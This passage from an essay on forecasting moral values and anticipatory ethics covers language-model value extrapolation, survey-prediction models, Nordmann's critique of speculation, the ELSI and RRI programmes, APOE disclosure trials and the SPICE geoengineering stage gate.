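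They then put moral questions to each model and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, which represent, for example, how it chooses between conflicting moral rules. In the prediction task, an algorithm receives preferences century by century and has to train an AI system whose values resemble those of later centuries. The score depends on how similar the system's numbers are to those of the later centuries' models, with extra weight for centuries further ahead.

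Qiu and colleagues compared algorithms that extrapolated from past changes with algorithms that trained the system only on the latest century's preferences. An algorithm that did not extrapolate scored highest, at 31.7, while the best extrapolating algorithm scored 31.3. With a different training technique, an extrapolating algorithm came first, but with a lower score of 29.5. The researchers call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

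The test has a serious leakage problem, because information about the answers gets into the data used to make the forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 on modern text, which covers the abolition of slavery and votes for women. Further training on old texts is unlikely to erase this information from the model that represents the 14th century. Qiu and colleagues also found that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Researchers could avoid the leakage by training a model from scratch on text written before a certain date, but relatively little text survives from the early centuries.

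Even without leakage, the scores would measure agreement with other models, not with people. Nobody surveyed people in the 14th century, and most of them could not write. The texts overrepresent clergy, lawyers and other educated people, so a change in who wrote books could look like a change in what society valued. Nine centuries also provide only eight changes from one century to the next to learn from.

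### Language models and survey answers

A second group of researchers uses language models to estimate how particular people would answer survey questions. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) combined a language model with General Social Survey answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. Their system represents each question, person and survey year as a list of 50 numbers. The language model supplies the starting numbers for each question, so questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system learns the numbers for people and years from the survey answers, then combines all three lists to estimate the probability that the person agrees.

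Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding some survey answers and having it predict them. They measured its accuracy as the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen person who agreed above a randomly chosen person who disagreed. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Hidden answers | Score |
|---|---|
| A question in a year before any the system had seen for that question | 0.842 |
| A question in a year after any the system had seen for that question | 0.852 |
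| A question the system had never seen in any year | 0.701 |

Kim and Lee's second task, which they call forecasting, is easier than predicting the future. If they hid the 2018 answers about same-sex marriage, the system could still learn from what the same people said about religion, sex and politics that year. Someone forecasting 2030 has no answers from 2030 to any question. The score also measures how well the system ranks people, so the system could score well even if it completely missed a ten-point rise in everyone's support for an opinion. Kim and Lee therefore also compared its estimates with national averages, which is a more relevant check for a forecaster.

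To guard against leakage, the researchers also ran tests in which they removed whole groups of related questions, since a hidden question about climate change is easy to fill in if the system has answers to a nearly identical one from the same year. For years in which the General Social Survey had not asked a question, they looked for matching polls by other organisations. Leakage through the language model is harder to remove. The model came out in 2023, after all the surveys, so its training data may have included accounts of how American opinion had changed. The system used the model only to represent the wording of questions, which probably limits the problem.

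The third score matters most for new technologies, because no survey has included questions about a device that doesn't exist yet. That score, 0.701, is well above chance but much lower than the others.

More recent work is cautious about letting models replace respondents. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, review evidence that simulated answers vary too little, reproduce stereotypes and shift with the wording of the prompt. They propose using the predictions only together with a real survey:

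estimate = average prediction for a large population file + average error among survey respondents

For example, a model might predict 60% support across a census file. Among the people in the survey, it predicts 58%, but only 51% agree. It overestimates support by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 53%. Even a badly biased model can help, as long as its predictions correlate with people's answers.

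Wei and Zhu used real survey answers to correct models' predictions on 83 questions about opinions and health. With statistical models trained on survey data, the results were as precise as those of a survey with about 7% to 12% more respondents. Language models helped less. The method could save a polling organisation some money, but forecasters can't use it to predict opinion in 2030, because the correction needs real answers from that year.

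### Technology as a missing input

All of these methods forecast from past opinion, people's ages, the arguments on each side, or text. Almost none includes a technology as an input. Someone could use them to estimate what Americans will think about abortion in 2030, but not how the estimate should change if artificial wombs become available in 2028.

Moral argument theory comes closest to being useful here because it doesn't need past data on the question. Researchers could already measure the argument advantage of a view about artificial wombs, for example. But a policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, where the theory's developers work, says the model is meant for moral questions and isn't suited to predicting opinion on subjects such as economics or technology. Whether cafés should allow smart glasses that record is both a moral and a technological question, so it is unclear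 whether the warning applies.

The main difficulty is that a technology can change the arguments. Before the contraceptive pill, opponents of sex before marriage could point to the risk of an unwanted pregnancy, an argument that nearly everyone accepts because it is about harm. The pill weakened this argument, so a researcher who had measured the arguments in 1955 and assumed they would stay the same would probably have underestimated how fast opinion would change.

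Researchers could study this effect by telling half of the participants that recording glasses work as they do now, and the other half that the glasses can also identify strangers by their faces. Both groups would choose arguments for and against allowing the glasses in cafés. Each group's argument advantage would give a forecast for its version of the technology, and researchers could use later surveys to check which forecast was closer. The weakness of this design is that participants would have to imagine living with a device they had never used.

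## The objection to speculation and the study of early users

Survey researchers struggle with new technology because they have to ask people about devices nobody has used. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks a similar difficulty undermines much of anticipatory ethics. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised ethicists in the debate about nanotechnology and human enhancement, both enthusiasts and opponents, for discussing brain implants and unlimited lifespans as if they were on their way.

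Nordmann uses the term "if-and-then" for the mistake of supposing that a technology might become possible and then demanding action now. For example, if doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann has no objection to that claim. He objects when people drop the "if" without checking whether it is true, and conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

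Extrapolation can also lead people to drop the "if". Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002 paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. But two measurements aren't enough to show how progress will continue. A straight line through these gives about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while constant exponential growth gives 2,000 by 2014, faster than anyone talks.

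The forecast for 2020 failed, but by less than a sceptic might have expected. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. These implants interpret attempts to speak, so Nordmann could still say that this is different from reading thoughts.

He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so ethicists who devote it to imaginary implants neglect technologies that already exist. His main example is deep brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, found that after more than a decade of debate, few of the technologies bioethicists discussed had developed far enough to raise the questions in their papers. This shows that the debate was early, but showing that it was wasteful would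 also require evidence that the same ethicists would otherwise have worked on something better.

Nordmann also complains that ethicists lend credibility to promoters. He quotes a Guardian article that called a future of routine brain implants anything but far-fetched because such scenarios had prompted fierce debate. An ethicist who publishes a condemnation of brain implants adds to that debate, and so makes them look more likely.

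One of Nordmann's examples, human-level artificial intelligence, has aged badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without it was making a big assumption that could turn out to be false. Nordmann treated the prospect as incredible and replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. His logic was sound, but governments and companies now take the possibility seriously, and the people who began thinking about it in 2006 had a useful head start.

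### Preparing without predicting

Nordmann goes further in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* and doubts that responsible innovation requires any knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station without predicting that one will. They know about planes, fires and reactors, so they are preparing for an accident in the world as it is. He also describes physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it hit a marked spot. Many let go too late, directly above the spot, although they knew the law of inertia and could have predicted the ball's path on paper.

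Nordmann contrasts these cases with a future that new technology has made profoundly different. People will by then have fitted the technology into their lives and adjusted their values to it, so they will judge it differently from us. He thinks we cannot imagine ourselves as these people, and that judging their technology by our values is paternalistic. He concludes that trying to anticipate such a future is incoherent. Danaher and Swierstra also start from the premise that technology changes values, but they conclude that we should study how it does so.

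Nordmann's argument is much stronger against judging the future than against describing it. Someone who forecasts that 60% of Irish adults will accept recording glasses in 2030 doesn't have to imagine being one of them, or think they would be wrong to accept the glasses. A regulator who refuses to look ahead also can't easily escape the charge of paternalism, because approving a technology today shapes the people who will live with it.

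Nordmann's distinction is still useful for sorting value forecasts. He accepts projections that extend known trends, such as rising sea levels. Generational replacement is a projection of this kind, because the young people already exist and pollsters have asked them what they think. At the other extreme are the values Morris forecasts for the age after fossil fuels and the later rounds of a techno-ethical scenario, where authors must judge what would be plausible in a world that is itself only plausible. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared".

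The blog post *What is anticipatory ethics about?* makes a similar complaint about "double forecasting" and claims, without offering data, that the available forecasting methods do no better than chance. The forecasts based on argument advantage did somewhat better than chance over three years, but that doesn't show that anyone can forecast a technology's effects and then people's reactions to them.

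Nordmann uses fracking as an example of the harm done by looking ahead. Fracking was an old idea, and it surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. But this could equally be an argument for more speculation. A scenario writer who had asked what would happen if an old drilling technique became cheap might have prepared them.

He still wants people to imagine other ways of living. He suggests presenting them as alternative worlds, like the distant countries in old utopian travel stories, and asking whether we would want to live there. Readers can then judge a society without privacy, for example, on its merits, without being told that it is coming.

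### Roache, Grunwald and Guston

The philosopher Rebecca Roache disputes the argument about scarce attention. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which may not be what is most current or most likely. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is improbable. She also thinks a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance.

The disagreement depends on how much harm ethicists can prevent, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a future brain implant has a 2% chance of harming ten million people, while a device already in hospitals is certain to harm 50,000. The expected harm from the implant is 200,000 people, four times as much as from the hospital device. But suppose ethicists could prevent half of the harm from the hospital device and only 5% of the harm from the implant, because nobody yet knows how the implant will work.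 They would spare 25,000 people by working on the hospital device and an expected 10,000 by working on the implant. Roache is right that probability alone shouldn't decide which technologies ethicists study, but her argument supports early work only where that work is effective.

Nordmann could add that nobody knows where the 2% comes from, and that promoters can always attract more attention by making larger claims. Roache's reply does not address these points, because she deliberately sets aside his complaint that speculation makes remote possibilities look likely.

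*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation on different grounds, drawing on the development of environmental ethics. Speculative thinking can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. These benefits don't depend on the imagined technology arriving. But Nordmann accepts most of this, since he thinks thought experiments are a good way for people to learn about themselves. He objects only when someone presents them as foresight.

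The philosopher Armin Grunwald partly agrees with Nordmann. He treats a vision of the future as evidence of what its promoters want and its critics fear in the present. For example, a company might release a film about a house that watches over an elderly widow. Even if no one ever builds the house, an analyst can ask why the film shows no visitors, what the company considers good care, and which features engineers can already supply. This answers the complaint about credibility better than Roache's reply does, because the analyst examines the company's promise instead of accepting it.

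Grunwald leaves room for speculation, as long as ethicists make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't call the result applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly proposes that the more features of a technology one has to make up, the more theoretical one's conclusions should stay. This is sensible, but a value forecaster loses something by adopting Grunwald's approach, because the film is good evidence of what a company hopes for now but weak evidence of what widows will want in 2040.

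Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, accepts the objection that nobody can know the future. He traces "anticipation" to Latin words for "beforehand" and "take", and connects it with "capacity". On his account, to anticipate is to build an ability to respond, which people do by discussing several plausible futures without committing to one. His centre at Arizona State University ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory developing a tabletop device to detect disease before symptoms appear. The scientists changed the focus of their research afterwards, an effect that doesn't depend on any of the scenarios coming true.

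This is close to Nordmann's firefighters, and the two men differ mainly over whether imagined futures are good training. Guston warns against the "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future and so helps to perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann thinks people who discuss possible futures as things to prepare for have already accepted that technology will decide how they live. Guston's argument is stronger when the participants can still change the technology, as the scientists in the workshop could. Museum visitors discussing the same scenario have much less control over what the laboratory does, so Nordmann's worry applies more to them.

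### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Promoters' promises can also help bring about the future they describe. Nordmann's example of such a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The computer industry used it as a roadmap. Forecasts about values can also fulfil themselves. If people keep hearing that everyone will soon accept camera glasses, those who object may decide they are in a shrinking minority and stop complaining. Other forecasts are self-defeating, because they alarm people enough to prevent what was forecast.

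Suppose that 60% of Irish adults would accept recording glasses in cafés in 2030 if nobody published a forecast. The table shows the result and the forecaster's error for three invented reactions.

| Reaction to the forecast | Result if the forecast is 60% | Result if the forecast is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (no error) | 60% (20 points) |
| Opinion moves halfway towards the forecast | 60% (no error) | 70% (10 points) |
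| Opponents organise, and acceptance falls by a quarter of the forecast figure | 45% (15 points) | 40% (40 points) |

In the second row, the bad forecast looks half as bad as it really was. In the third, a forecaster who correctly predicted what would happen without a forecast appears to have missed by 15 points. Someone who understood this backlash could publish a forecast of 48%. Acceptance would then fall by 12 points, from 60% to 48%, and the forecast would be right. But a forecaster is unlikely to know the size of the reaction in advance.

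Scoring rules can also reward influence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a well-known forecaster raises this to 90% by announcing that it is 90% likely. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.09, which is better than the 0.25 expected for an obscure forecaster who says 50% and affects nothing. The well-known forecaster looks more skilful only because the announcement persuaded people.

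Forecasters can reduce the problem in three ways. They can seal their predictions until the forecast date has passed, though the predictions then can't serve as warnings. They can make conditional forecasts, such as 55% acceptance if no city bans the glasses and 35% if Dublin does, but researchers can then score only the forecast whose condition occurs. They can also measure how people react to a forecast by showing it to a random half of survey respondents and comparing the two halves' opinions. This would capture the immediate effect but miss campaigns that took years to organise.

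Most value forecasts don't need these precautions. Very few of the Americans who answered the 2021 General Social Survey can have seen the forecasts by Strimling and his colleagues. The problem is more serious when the forecaster is powerful. If people do get used to Meta's glasses, as Bosworth predicts, his company's advertising may be part of the reason, so he should get less credit for the prediction than an outsider would.

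Danaher accepts that value forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, but says this is true of all studies of the future. He hopes that thinking about a wider range of possible values would make people's reactions less emotional. That seems plausible if a forecast maps many possibilities, but less so if it gives a single striking number, which is easier to put in a headline.

### Early reactions to Google Glass

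In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek argue that techno-ethical scenarios are too speculative to be reliable, and that people who introduce technologies as social experiments give up on anticipating their effects. They propose studying "morality in the making" instead, by looking at how people talk about their values when they first encounter a technology.

Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussion of Google Glass. Unlike readers of a scenario, the people in these discussions were reacting to an actual device with known features. They also raised the concerns that mattered to them, since nobody had asked them to discuss ethics. Kudina and Verbeek took their definitions of privacy from what these people meant by it, whereas Brey's ethicist would begin with a definition and check the device against it.

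The next table uses invented comments to illustrate this kind of reading. The researcher asks which feature of the device prompted each comment, and then what the writer must mean by privacy.

| Comment | Feature that prompted it | Meaning of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| I can't tell if he's filming or just looking at me | A camera at eye level | Knowing when someone is recording |
| I was drunk, and now it's there for ever | Stored video | Being forgotten by strangers |
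| The company will know everything I look at | A camera that follows the wearer's gaze | Keeping one's own attention to oneself |

A brighter recording light would address only the first complaint. The third comes from the wearer, whom people would tend to overlook in a debate about bystanders. A designer could therefore learn a lot from these remarks before anyone knew how many people agreed with them.

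Kudina and Verbeek found that people were articulating new meanings of privacy in response to Glass. They describe the result as a modest form of anticipation, which is fair. The study is evidence that people can begin to reinterpret a value while a technology is still being introduced. But it doesn't show how many people shared each new meaning or whether the meanings lasted, so it isn't a value forecast. Kudina has since developed the approach in a book, *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation).

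People who comment online are also unlikely to be representative. Few people owned Glass, so most of those discussing it had probably never worn it, and angry or enthusiastic people are more likely to post. Researchers could now test the method using Meta's glasses. One group could list the meanings of privacy in discussions of Glass from 2013, and another group, without seeing that list, could do the same for discussions of Meta's glasses from 2025 and 2026. If most of the later meanings were already present in 2013, early reactions would be a good guide to later complaints. If new meanings had appeared, researchers could check whether new features, such as the AI assistant in Meta's glasses, had prompted them.

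### Social experiments and adaptable designs

Ibo van de Poel suggests treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects will appear only when people use it. Companies already run such experiments whenever they launch a product, but usually without the safeguards of a medical trial. Van de Poel wants companies to start small, monitor what happens, remain able to stop, and expand only as they learn more. He also wants the people affected to know about the experiment and be able to influence it or withdraw. Nordmann approves of learning from real-world experiments because it doesn't require knowing the future.

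A city could let twenty cafés admit people wearing recording glasses for a year, and compare them with twenty similar cafés that don't. Researchers would count complaints, watch whether customers moved away from wearers, and ask staff what they thought. The city would commit beforehand to ending the trial if, say, harassment reports doubled. Customers could easily withdraw by going to another café, but a waiter who needs the job would find it harder.

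Value change makes the results harder to interpret. If customers object in January and don't mind in December, researchers would need to find out why. They could interview customers who had left, and ask the remaining ones for the reasons behind their opinions. Those reasons could help distinguish people who have learned something about the glasses ("I found out that the videos are deleted") from people who may only have got used to them ("you stop noticing").

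Van de Poel also proposes designing for value change. Danaher mentions him, along with Kudina and Verbeek, among those who want designers to allow for possible changes in values. A designer can make a product adaptable, so that engineers can alter it later; flexible, so that people can use it in different ways; or robust, so that it remains acceptable under a range of values. For smart glasses, a recording light controlled by software is adaptable, a sliding cover over the lens is flexible, and a model without a camera is robust against almost any change in how people think about being filmed.

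This approach needs only a rough idea of which values might change, so it works even when forecasts are poor. But a glasses maker that gives up the camera loses the customers who want one. Adaptability also makes unwelcome changes easier. If a company can brighten the recording light with an update, it can use another update to add face recognition, which people who accepted the original glasses may never have agreed to.

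### Values in old texts

Researchers can also look for value change in texts written as earlier technologies spread. Van de Poel and his colleagues have done this with topic models of the literature on energy technologies. A topic model groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. "Emissions", "climate" and "renewable" might form one group, and "blackout", "supply" and "reserve" another. Researchers decide which groups correspond to values such as sustainability or security of supply, then measure how much of each year's writing is about each value.

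The texts already exist, so researchers can study decades of change without waiting. But the amount people write about a value is a poor measure of how much they care about it. People almost never mention what Swierstra and Rip call "cold" norms, because nobody questions them, so a sudden rise in articles about privacy could mean that people value it more or that it has come under threat. A word can also change its meaning, as "privacy" did when people began to apply it to data. Researchers would have to read a sample of the texts from each period to find out which of these had happened.

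### Evidence that arrives after use begins

All of these empirical methods, apart from the study of old texts, need people who are using, or at least reacting to, a real technology. Kudina and Verbeek's study first appeared in August 2018, three years after Google stopped selling Glass to consumers. Researchers could work much faster, but companies can sell new products quickly too. A twelve-month study that began with the first people to buy smart glasses in 2025 would have reached regulators when millions of people already owned them, which is the later half of the Collingridge dilemma.

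Studying early users also can't reveal norms that depend on nearly everyone having the technology. For example, anger at slow replies could not have shown up among the first owners of mobile phones, because most of their friends didn't have one. Someone writing a scenario in 1995 could still have anticipated that anger.

A partial solution would be to make a technology common in one small place first. Researchers could lend recording glasses to every willing adult in a village for a year and see whether people began to expect things of one another, such as a video of any meeting they had missed. The villagers would be volunteers and would know that the trial was temporary, so they might be more tolerant than people who expected the glasses to stay. But researchers would learn something about life among many wearers while a regulator could still easily refuse to allow the glasses elsewhere.

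## Anticipation inside research programmes

Evidence from early users often arrives too late to change a technology, so some governments pay ethicists, lawyers and social scientists to work alongside the scientists before there are any users. The money usually comes from the same budget as the science. Many of these programmes follow the one attached to the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. That programme funded research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics.

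### The ELSI programme

James Watson, the Human Genome Project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. Grants for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) received 3% of his centre's budget at first and 5% from 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American sponsor, set aside 3%. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on ELSI research. The ELSI programme outlived the project and had a budget of about $23 million in 2021.

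Most of the money went to academics, who competed for grants in nine areas. These included fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, reproductive decisions, and how people react to information about their own genes. A working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine was supposed to turn the findings into options for policymakers. Its task force on insurance, for example, sent recommendations to the White House team planning health-care reform. The reform bill failed, but under a 1996 health insurance law, a genetic test result no longer counted as a pre-existing condition if the person wasn't ill.

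The programme soon lost this route to policy. In 1996 the working group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. The other members resigned after an outside review, and the group's work had ended by 1997. Advisory committees took over some of its policy role. In 2005 the programme's advisers noted that ELSI, as a federal grant scheme, had no legal power to make specific policy recommendations to Congress.

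Critics also doubted that ELSI researchers could be independent of the scientists who controlled their funding. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* reports that Watson said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". His motives are a reason to look at which questions the research left out, though they don't show that the research was bad.

In 1991 an ELSI workshop chose four priorities. Three concerned the introduction of genetic tests, the privacy of the results, and discrimination by employers and insurers. Choosing these three was issue identification, because the participants already knew they valued privacy and fairness. The fourth was to find out how the project might change people's ideas of disease, normality and humanness, which comes close to asking for a value forecast. This priority seems to have attracted much less work. A 2000 review found very few philosophical or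 sociological analyses among the grants, and Dolan and colleagues suggest that the institute preferred research that would help bring genetics into medicine.

### Distress from learning a genetic risk

One early worry was that people would suffer if they learned they had a high risk of a disease that nobody could prevent, such as Alzheimer's. People who carry the ε4 variant of the APOE gene are more likely to develop Alzheimer's, and experts agreed that telling them would cause distress without any medical benefit, according to American Medical News (2009).

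The REVEAL trial tested this belief (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009, *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*). The researchers recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's. Everyone attended a 90-minute information session and gave blood. The researchers then randomly chose 111 to hear their APOE result, and gave the other 51 only a risk estimate that did not use it.

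Over the following year, anxiety averaged 4.5 out of 63 among those who heard their result and 4.4 among those who didn't. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7 out of 60. Distress about the test itself was higher among carriers, averaging 8.5 compared with 4.8 among non-carriers, on a 75-point scale where a score of at least 20 may indicate significant distress. The experts were right that bad news would upset people more than good news, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

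Withholding the results also had drawbacks. About 16% of the people who didn't receive them dropped out, compared with 5% of those who did, and some had complained about not being told.

The volunteers were unusually well prepared. The researchers excluded people with high anxiety or depression, and anyone who dreaded the result could decline to take part. The trial is good evidence that screened people can cope with the news if a counsellor explains it, but it is little evidence of how people cope when they open the result alone at home.

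According to MDedge, three of the early REVEAL trials together included only 28 people with two copies of ε4, which carries the highest risk. In *CONNECT4 APOE*, Wood, Langbaum and colleagues (2026) studied 598 people who heard their results by telephone or video, including 130 with two copies. A few days later, distress about the test averaged about 9 or 10 out of 60 among those with two copies and below 4 among non-carriers. After six months, depression in the two-copy group had risen by at most about half a point on a 15-point scale. Because everyone received a result, the study can't show how they would have felt without one.

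Many participants had probably feared a worse result. Before the test, they put their chance of developing Alzheimer's at about 47% on average, and a few days afterwards their estimates were 13 to 16 percentage points lower. The experts may not have considered that people with an affected parent were already worried, so even a bad result could be less frightening than what they had imagined.

The focus on distress also drew attention away from other effects. Bemelmans, Tromp and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, reviewed 14 studies, 11 of them based on REVEAL. In one of the other three, carriers who knew their result recalled less of a story than carriers who didn't, scoring 22.9 out of 50 against 31.9. The study matched the two groups but did not randomly assign people to them, so the difference may have another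 cause. If knowing the result caused it, then knowing about a risk to one's memory can worsen performance on a memory test, an effect that an anxiety questionnaire would not measure.

The professional norm against testing healthy people is now under pressure. *Now is the time* argues that doctors should reconsider it for people with an affected parent or sibling. Wood and colleagues report that doctors should now test patients before giving them new anti-amyloid drugs, which are riskier for carriers. Those patients' relatives will probably want to be tested too. Doctors may still share the value behind the norm, that they shouldn't burden people with useless information, but disagree about whether this information is useless. A forecaster in 1990 could have predicted the change by asking what the norm depended on and how a treatment would affect it.

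### Genetic discrimination

The other leading worry was that employers and insurers would use genetic tests to reject people. This worry had some basis, since in 2001 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a railway company that had secretly tested injured workers for a genetic condition. The company settled for $2.2 million.

Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse people or charge them more, and bars employers with at least 15 staff from using it to decide whom to hire, fire or promote. Dolan and colleagues list it among the outcomes of ELSI research, though Congress might have passed a similar law anyway.

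Few people have complained under the employment rules, as EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) shows.

| Fiscal year | Complaints that include a genetic claim | Share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 238 | 0.26% |
| 2017 | 206 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 0.65% |

These are allegations, and the EEOC doesn't uphold all of them. Lawsuits are even rarer. Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024* reports that 1.8% of the 111 suits the agency filed that year, or two, included a genetic claim.

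The jump in 2020 may have little to do with genetic tests. Under GINA, a relative's illness counts as genetic information, so an employer who asked during the pandemic whether anyone in a worker's family had Covid-19 could have broken the law. In the best-known case to reach a jury, a warehouse company had taken DNA samples from two workers to find out who was leaving faeces on the floor. The jury awarded the workers more than $2 million in 2015. Neither situation resembles what people feared in 1990, that companies would reject healthy applicants because of a gene for a future disease.

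The low numbers could mean that this kind of discrimination was never likely, that the law deters it, or that victims don't know they can complain. The complaint figures don't show which explanation is right, though the National Law Review favours the last. If the law is a deterrent, the original prediction was self-defeating, and it only appears to have failed because it helped prevent the discrimination it predicted.

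Life, disability and long-term care insurance, which GINA doesn't cover, would be a better place to look. In the first REVEAL trial, 16.7% of the people who learned that they carried ε4 changed their long-term care insurance within a year, compared with 4.35% of those who received no result. The numbers were small, about eight people and two, but later REVEAL data showed a similar pattern. If people with ε4 buy more cover and insurers can't see why, insurers lose money, so they have a strong motive to ask for test results. The worry about discrimination was therefore probably best founded for the kinds of insurance that Congress left out of GINA.

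### Anticipatory governance in Arizona

American planners copied the ELSI model for nanotechnology but tried to bring the social research closer to the laboratory. A law of 2003 called for research on the societal effects of nanotechnology alongside the science, and in 2005 the National Science Foundation funded David Guston's centre at Arizona State University. He organised its work around three activities, which he called anticipatory governance:

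- **Foresight** meant developing scenarios, such as those of the NanoFutures project.
- **Engagement** meant asking ordinary people about the technology before most of them had an opinion. In 2008 the centre helped to run a forum in which citizens at six sites discussed the use of technology to enhance human abilities.
- **Integration** meant placing social scientists and philosophers inside laboratories.

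Integration was the most original of these. Over about twelve weeks, a visiting researcher would meet a scientist regularly to identify a decision the scientist was about to make and discuss the considerations that affected it, the alternatives and the likely results. If a student was choosing a solvent, for instance, the visitor might ask who would dispose of the waste and whether a less toxic one would work. The questions concerned the next experiment, so the visitor didn't need to know what society would look like in 2040.

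Scientists who took part reported changes to safety practices, materials and some research plans, which is more than most ELSI grants achieved inside laboratories. But the evidence comes mainly from case studies by the visitors, without a comparison group, so the scientists might have made the same changes anyway. The decisions were also small. A student can change a solvent, but has little influence over whether a company turns the research into a sensor that people wear all day.

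Foresight was the only one of the three activities that could have produced value forecasts, and Guston did not intend it to. The citizens' forum showed what people thought after learning about human enhancement, and their views might be a clue to later opinion. To turn those views into a forecast, the organisers would have had to predict what an ordinary survey would find in, say, 2018.

### Responsible research and innovation

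European governments funded work similar to ELSI from 1994, under the name ELSA (with "aspects" in place of "implications"). By the early 2010s, officials at the European Commission were promoting a new label, responsible research and innovation (RRI). The best-known academic version comes from Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who in 2013 gave it four dimensions:

- **Anticipation:** researchers ask what their work could lead to, including effects that nobody intends.
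- **Reflexivity:** they examine their own assumptions and purposes.
- **Inclusion:** they involve the public and the people their work might affect.
- **Responsiveness:** they change course if the answers give them reason to.

Responsiveness is the important addition, because without it the other three can produce a report that nobody acts on. *Responsibility for Assistive Technologies* (Thorstensen, 2019) quotes some of the questions Stilgoe and his colleagues recommend, including how the impacts of a product might change and what people might never know about it. A research team could use these questions to consider value change, but could also answer them fully without mentioning values.

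The Commission instead divided RRI into "keys": public engagement, open access to publications, gender equality, ethics and science education. A university could make progress on several of these without anticipating what people would do with its results, for instance by making its papers free to read.

Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) argue in *Adapt or perish?* that anticipation was not new in RRI, because ELSA researchers already practised it. They think the novelty was a greater emphasis on jobs, competitiveness and cooperation with industry, and they fear that researchers will adopt the aims of the companies they are supposed to study. This worry seems fair, particularly for questions of value, because a company has much more use for a study of whether customers will accept its product than for one of whether they will come to regret it.

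### A stage gate for SPICE

RRI had its clearest effect on a decision in a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its scientists studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They wanted to test a delivery system by tethering a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pumping a small amount of water up a hose.

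The research council that funded the project added a stage gate, a point at which work stops until a panel agrees it can continue. In June 2011 the panel assessed the plans against five criteria.

| Criterion | Panel's view |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks and can manage them | Met |
| The test complies with regulations | Met |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly | More work needed |
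| The team has described possible applications and impacts, and will keep them under review | More work needed |
| The team has a way to find out what the public and others think | More work needed |

The experiment's hard impacts were acceptable, since spraying some water over an airfield was nearly harmless. The panel's doubts were about what the test might lead to. In September the council postponed it, while campaigners led by the ETC Group called for its cancellation. The following May, the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it. He cited the lack of rules for geoengineering research and a patent application for similar technology by people connected with the project, which created a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

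The stage gate can be credited with the delay, because the panel's findings gave the council a reason to wait. It deserves less credit for the cancellation, which also depended on the patent and perhaps on the campaign. The researchers who proposed the four dimensions helped to oversee SPICE and drew on that experience in writing their framework, so the project is more an illustration of RRI than an independent test of it.

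Public discussions held for the project support the panel's approach. Nearly all participants were willing to consider the balloon test as research, but very few were comfortable with using the particles to deal with climate change. A council that asked only about the test would have missed most of their concern.

Neither the panel nor the participants had to predict how opinion would develop. Some critics did predict that geoengineering research would make people less willing to cut emissions. This is fairly close to a value forecast, and researchers have since tested it in survey experiments, with mixed results. If the panel had made such an experiment a condition, the stage gate could have produced evidence about value change as well as a list of issues.

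### After Horizon 2020

RRI was officially a theme of the whole of Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. But the part responsible for it, Science with and for Society, received about €462 million, or roughly 0.6% of the total, compared with ELSI's 5%. Researchers from a European project called NewHoRRIzon studied Horizon 2020 in practice and reported in 2020 that it had not integrated ethics, open access and public engagement consistently.

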